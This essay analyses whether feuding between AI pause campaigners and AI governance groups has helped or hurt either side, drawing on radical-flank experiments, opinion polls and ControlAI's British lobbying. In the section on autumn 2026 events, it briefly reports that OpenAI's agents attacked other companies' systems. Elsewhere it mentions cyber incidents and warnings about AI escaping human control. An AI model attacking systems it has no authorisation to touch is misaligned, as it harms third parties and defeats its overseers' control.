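The evidence makes it very hard to believe that Amodei invented the danger to help Anthropic. But the strongest answer to Alexander accepts that Amodei is sincere and looks at the effects of his proposals instead. Olson quotes the investor Gavin Baker, who was sure that Amodei meant what he said about pacing and still thought the proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley had made the related argument that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could preserve their lead. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is making the industry more concentrated and less transparent.

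Vitalik Buterin, whose gift helped endow FLI, reached a similar view without opposing the safety movement. Alexander had defended a plan in which careful companies build dangerous AI first and use their lead to make it safe. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) replied that this plan works in practice just like an openly domineering one, because in both, a group that considers itself good races to get power before anyone else. Kokotajlo's sacrifice supports this answer too. If leaving can cost someone $2 million, those who stay have a strong financial reason to find their employer's plans acceptable, even if they are honest.

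Sincerity therefore can't settle whether a particular rule mainly serves Anthropic, so people have to read the rule. They could do so the day after Alexander's essay appeared, when Politico published Anthropic's draft bill. Critics could reasonably see self-interest in the bill, but not the kind Sacks had alleged, because it would have placed only light requirements on Anthropic and overridden the state rules he had blamed the company for encouraging.

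### Quotation, independent discovery or resemblance

An opponent who took an accusation from pause advocates would probably name or link to them, or repeat something only they had reported, such as Elmore's account of her dealings with Open Philanthropy. The table compares opponents' main accusations with those made by pause advocates.

| Accuser | Claim | What the accuser objects to | Relation to the pause advocates' charge |
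|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks | Anthropic uses fear to get favorable rules | Too much regulation | Resemblance |
| OpenAI | Musk may be behind its nonprofit critics | Opposition to its restructuring | Resemblance |
| Bass | Anthropic shares fund the groups around METR | Alarm about AI | Nearly the same charge, apparently independent |
| Gyges | METR is too close to Anthropic to check it | Weak oversight | The same charge, apparently independent |
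| Foundation for Freedom Online | Investors in AI companies fund their assessors | Evaluators' power over AI | One shared claim, otherwise resemblance |
| Wang | Effective altruists planned the slowdown campaign | A government-ordered slowdown | Resemblance |

The opponents' accusations on record therefore mostly just resemble those of pause advocates, though a few people made the same charge independently. They could do so because the facts were already public in Politico's reporting, grant records and METR's own disclosures. The closest thing to open cooperation is the MisAnthropic Statement, which a leading advocate of faster AI signed alongside pause campaigners, but it came two months after the attacks on METR. Since they all use X, some opponents may have picked up the idea there from pause advocates without crediting them, which counting quotations would not detect.

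People who agree about the ties draw opposite conclusions from them. Bass expects Anthropic's money to spread so much fear that the United States slows down and China wins. Williams wants AI stopped, and thinks the movement's closeness to the companies has made it unfit to lead that effort (*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, 2026).

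## Has the infighting helped or hurt either side?

Both sides have gained ground since 2023, but nobody has shown that their quarrel caused or prevented any of those gains. Legislators in Washington and London have proposed bans on superintelligence, while governance groups have won state laws and a place for evaluators inside AI companies. Some people have lost donations and allies over the quarrel, mostly on the pause side. Its effect on the public and on lawmakers is unknown, partly because people who discuss it often confuse open quarrels with the way a radical group can change how people see a moderate one without ever mentioning it. In an open quarrel, each group also tells people what is wrong with the other. Social scientists have run good experiments on radical groups, but there seems to be no comparable experiment on open quarrels between allies.

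### Radical demands and radical tactics

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, one on animal rights with 1,116 people and one on climate change with 1,656. Participants read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group. Only the description of the first group varied between participants. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within a year. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

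The table shows average support for the moderate group.

| The first group's tactics and demands | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics, moderate demands | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Moderate tactics, radical demands | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Radical tactics, moderate demands | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Radical tactics, radical demands | 5.17 | 72.80 |

Across both kinds of demand, radical tactics slightly raised support for the moderate group, from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.31 to 73.15 in the climate one. Each rise is about 0.14 of a standard deviation, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of support to about the 56th. Radical demands had no statistically detectable effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment.

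PauseAI pursues a radical demand through marches, petitions and meetings, and the experiments found no reliable benefit to moderates from that combination. Stop AI, which blocks doors, is closer to the groups with radical tactics in the experiments, though those groups went further. Campaigners who say that demanding a pause makes reporting rules look reasonable may therefore be crediting the wrong group. Leicht separately doubts the effect because he can't find moderate senators who benefit from it.

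In the animal rights experiment, a radical demand lowered support for the radical group itself from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the drop caused by radical tactics (3.94 to 2.99). But the group demanded that people stop eating animals altogether, which is probably much less popular than slowing down AI, so demanding a pause may reduce support for PauseAI far less.

Participants also read about the two groups one after the other, which makes a contrast easier to notice. Someone who hears about Stop AI in February and a think tank in June could easily lump them together. The main results also concern support for organizations. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics didn't change people's answers about the wider cause, such as whether they would eat less meat, so moderates can apparently gain supporters without any shift in the Overton window.

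### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

Real protests also provide some evidence. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, surveyed 1,415 people before and after a week in November 2022 when the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil went together with greater support for Friends of the Earth, a much milder environmental group, within two weeks. But everyone in Britain could see the same news, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. The United Nations also held its annual climate summit that month, and people who follow the news closely would have noticed both the summit and the protests.

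The disruption doesn't seem to have damaged the cause. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had YouGov survey about 2,000 people on each of three dates in spring 2022, before, during and after most of an earlier wave of protests. Support for climate policies did not fall. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, which combines media analysis with opinion surveys, credits the group with a lot of publicity but limited success beyond that.

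Moderates do not always gain, however. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave people made-up newspaper articles about protests. Adding a radical group raised support for the moderates among 485 participants in a study of a British university's cuts to sustainable catering. Among 455 participants in a study of American fracking, it only lowered support for the radicals, and people who already sympathized with the cause reacted most strongly.

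Studies more consistently find that radical tactics hurt the radicals themselves. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found across six experiments that extreme protest made people identify less with a cause. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, which covers three related experiments, counts inflammatory language as an extreme tactic, alongside blocking traffic and damaging property. By that definition, a campaigner who says working at an AI lab is evil could lose public support without breaking any law.

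### What accusations between allies could do

The two groups in Simpson and colleagues' experiments never mentioned each other. The researchers thought a moderate group might gain more support by openly distancing itself from the radicals, and could lose support if opponents convinced the public that they were really one group. Governance groups that avoid PauseAI are acting on something like this theory, and so is PauseAI when it disowns Stop AI.

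When Elmore says that Open Philanthropy serves Anthropic's interests, she gives people a reason to distrust the groups it funds. That might hurt those groups with voters who dislike technology companies, but it might also help them with business-minded legislators who see a campaigner's hostility as a point in their favor. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

A survey experiment could measure the effect of the infighting fairly cheaply. One set of participants would read about a governance group alone, and a second would read about the same group alongside PauseAI. A third would read the second set's material plus PauseAI's accusation of capture, and a fourth would read that material plus the governance group's criticism of PauseAI. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two sets at the usual 5% significance level, each set needs about 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d² people, where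 d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. If d is 0.14, as in the experiments on radical tactics, that comes to 800 people per set, or 3,200 in all.

Studies of how people respond to AI safety messages are mostly about the danger itself. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The attendees' median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would kill or severely disempower humanity rose from 50% to 70%. The share who thought reducing the risk should be a global priority hardly changed, rising from 93% to 96%, or by about three people. The attendees had chosen to come, the study had no comparison group, and Soares co-wrote the book.

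Experts were harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gave AI experts short texts on AI safety, including one by Stuart Russell. They became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to rule out chance. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that warning the public directly about extinction may not work, because people react badly to it and years of prominent warnings had not clearly increased interest in regulation. If that is right, governance groups that avoid the word "extinction" in public are making a sensible choice, although British legislators have reacted better to the word.

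### What Americans tell pollsters

By autumn 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but whether they want a pause depends a good deal on how the question is worded. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". A person who answers "too fast" may want a treaty or only want companies to report accidents. When pollsters distinguished slowing from stopping, Americans preferred to slow development, according to *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026).

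FLI's poll the year before had the same headline number, but its question was about a future system and included a condition, scientific agreement on safety, that few people would want to reject. Someone could support that condition and still be happy with today's models and the companies that make them.

Governance groups have the larger public majority on their side. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, while 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. Quinnipiac's Brian O'Neill added that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Transformer cites a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic in which every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. These results are compatible because many people will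 say that extinction worries them if a pollster brings it up, but still care more about their jobs.

One AP-NORC result should especially encourage pause advocates. About eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly fewer than half said this about competing with China. Competition with China, the usual objection to a national pause, may therefore matter less to voters than to the officials who raise it. However, the polls don't show that campaigners produced these opinions. Heads of AI companies had called for a slowdown a few weeks before the AP-NORC results came out, and Ortutay and Sanders mention those calls.

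### ControlAI's British campaign

ControlAI has the best-documented record on the pause side. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that 125 British legislators had signed the group's statement by 5 May 2026, up from none in December 2024. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. About 7% of the House of Commons had signed.

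The statement mentions the risk of extinction, says that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". It doesn't ask for a pause or a ban, and many governance groups could support its demand. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of support for a halt, but good evidence that mentioning extinction doesn't necessarily make legislators stop listening.

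A clearer test came in September. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that ControlAI drafted it. More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, and they also wanted Burnham to seek an international agreement during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. The government rejected the bill, and private members' bills like Sobel's very rarely become law. But Alfour had said that ControlAI would ask legislators for a series of harder commitments, and many legislators made one.

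lgonza and a co-author thought the campaign unusually fast. It gained signatures at a rate of about 94 a year, compared with about 45 a year for Zero Hour, a campaign for a climate and nature bill. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months. The authors belong to a community that some of ControlAI's staff helped found, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft, all of which they disclose. A bigger problem is that none of the eight campaigns they chose for comparison was about AI. To learn whether ControlAI's blunt message works better than a cautious one, they would need a governance group that had briefed similar legislators more cautiously.

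ControlAI also won these signatures mainly by lobbying politicians directly. About three advisers held more than 160 meetings, and roughly half of the politicians who had not already supported the campaign signed after meeting them. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians over 10,000 emails, which directly produced an estimated five to ten signatures, or 4 to 8 percent of the total. These results give little support to PauseAI's argument that politicians need to hear from voters. The argument could still be right about votes on binding laws, where a politician has more to lose.

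Some of the campaign's results would also suit moderates. In March 2026 Sobel proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. Ten other MPs from three parties had joined him, but by early May the Commons had not yet considered the amendment. If a government that refuses a ban accepts this power instead, that would be a good example of a radical demand helping a moderate one.

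Signatures do not necessarily bring access to ministers. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, British ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. In Canada, ControlAI briefed legislators, and a series of parliamentary hearings followed. ControlAI (2026) lists Leahy, Max Tegmark of FLI and Malo Bourgon of MIRI among the witnesses. In the United States, ControlAI counts more than 195,000 messages from citizens to their elected officials, although one person can send many.

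### Marches and members

Street protests have grown much less than public concern. PauseAI counted 300 people at a London protest in February 2026. In San Francisco the next month, Transformer put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, mostly men and nearly all white. About a hundred came to the protest outside Anthropic in November, after two months of almost constant news coverage of AI's dangers. The events had different organizers and took place in different cities, so the counts don't form a proper trend, but none of them suggests a mass movement.

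PauseAI has grown in other ways. Da Rui and Fournes reported in mid-2026 that it had more than 15 national groups and received about 200 volunteer applications a month. The French branch had over a hundred paying members and had started ten local groups since December. Da Rui and Fournes gave no comparable figures for earlier years, and PauseAI had only recently begun counting participants in its campaigns.

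Most governance groups have no members, so their growth shows in grants, staff and access, such as METR's work inside Anthropic. By these measures they are far ahead of PauseAI, and the dispute hasn't visibly slowed them. This doesn't show that the criticism was harmless, because donors had more to give as their AI shares rose in value, and frightening incidents gave companies more reason to invite evaluators in. A group could have grown quickly and still have lost a grant or a meeting because of the criticism.

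The movement against genetically modified crops suggests that small protests can matter if other conditions are right. *Go mobilize*, a 2023 study of that movement for people considering AI protests, found that small protests had received far more media attention than their size would suggest, and that sudden, alarming events had been crucial in turning Europe against the crops. AI protesters at the time mainly lacked political allies, since it was unclear whether any policymaker supported a pause. By September 2026 pause advocates had allies and alarming events had occurred, though there were disputes about who deserved credit for the allies.

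### What officials say persuaded them

When officials explain why they became worried about AI, they mostly cite security services, scientists and AI companies. In an article for RUSI, a defence and security think tank, a former British defence secretary compared the threat of superintelligence to nuclear war and pointed to warnings from leading scientists and AI chief executives. According to the House of Lords Library, the peer who asked for a debate on advanced AI in January 2026 based his question on a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about autonomous systems that might escape human control.

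*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) connects Congress's interest in AI to recent cyber incidents that raised fears of developers losing control of their models. Sanders told Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that he didn't want a system smarter than people that could act independently of them. He had heard that argument directly from Yudkowsky and Soares in February. Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, also helped pause advocates by endorsing his bill, though pause advocates tend to distrust those employees more than governance-focused groups do.

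Such accounts probably understate what campaigners did, because a politician sounds more serious quoting a spy chief than quoting an activist, even if the activist arranged the briefing. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, reports that Luciana Berger, a Labour peer, was leading the push in London through ControlAI. In Europe, Da Rui and Fournes say that a PauseAI conference led Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, to suggest that the EU's code of practice might restrict development beyond certain capabilities. If their account is right, a group that wants a treaty moved a legislator toward a stricter version of the governance groups' approach.

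None of these officials mentions the quarrel. No lawmaker seems to have publicly cited it as a reason to support or reject a bill. The opponents who made similar accusations against safety groups mostly relied on other evidence.

### Traces of the quarrel itself

The infighting has most visibly damaged fundraising and personal relations. Both PauseAI groups lost at least one possible donor because of Elmore's posts, though the posts appealed to another. The posts also complicated the international organization's appeal for money in mid-2026, when a reader objected that it had not properly explained its history with PauseAI US. Its staff promised an answer and spent part of the discussion defending their good faith.

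A few people and organizations have moved toward the campaigners, but none gives the capture charge as the main reason. Arnold joined the November protest because of Anthropic's behavior and weak legislative proposals. MIRI treated public persuasion as a distraction for decades, but now devotes itself to persuading the public because its leaders came to expect disaster without a halt. Soares spoke at the San Francisco march in March.

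New coalitions have formed despite the quarrel. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* brought PauseAI, ControlAI and FLI together with teachers, religious leaders, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The MisAnthropic Statement put Elmore and the Center for AI Safety on the same side.

The criticism has also had one modest public benefit. It prompted Muehlhauser to publish his list of grantees who criticize AI companies, which told outsiders something about the funder that they would not otherwise have known. That helps people on either side judge governance groups fairly.

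### Why before-and-after comparisons fail

Comparing 2023 with 2026 cannot by itself show whether the quarrel helped or hurt either side, because AI also became much more capable and more alarming over that period. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) points out that expert statements, government action and public opinion had all moved in the same direction, and any of these could have influenced the others.

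The effects of events in autumn 2026 are especially hard to separate. OpenAI's agents had been attacking other companies' systems that summer. Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 7 September, Sobel introduced his bill on 8 September, and Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September. Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 23 September. The Quinnipiac and AP-NORC polls came out on 30 September and 8 October. A poll taken after these events can't show which of them changed people's minds, let alone what a dispute among activists contributed.

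Suppose, with invented numbers, that polls show support for regulating AI rose by 10 percentage points in a year. If the year's alarming events alone would have raised support by 12 points, then everything else, including the infighting, lowered it by 2. If the events alone would have raised it by 6, everything else raised it by 4. The polls would show the same result in both cases.

Researchers can get around this by comparing people who live through the same events but hear different things from campaigners. ControlAI is well placed to try this because it approaches legislators a few at a time. It could choose at random which legislators to brief first, then compare their speeches and signatures with those of colleagues still waiting for a meeting. A governance group could brief a third randomly chosen set without mentioning extinction or a ban. If those legislators did more for AI safety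 than the ones ControlAI had briefed, governance groups would finally have direct evidence for their worry about credibility.
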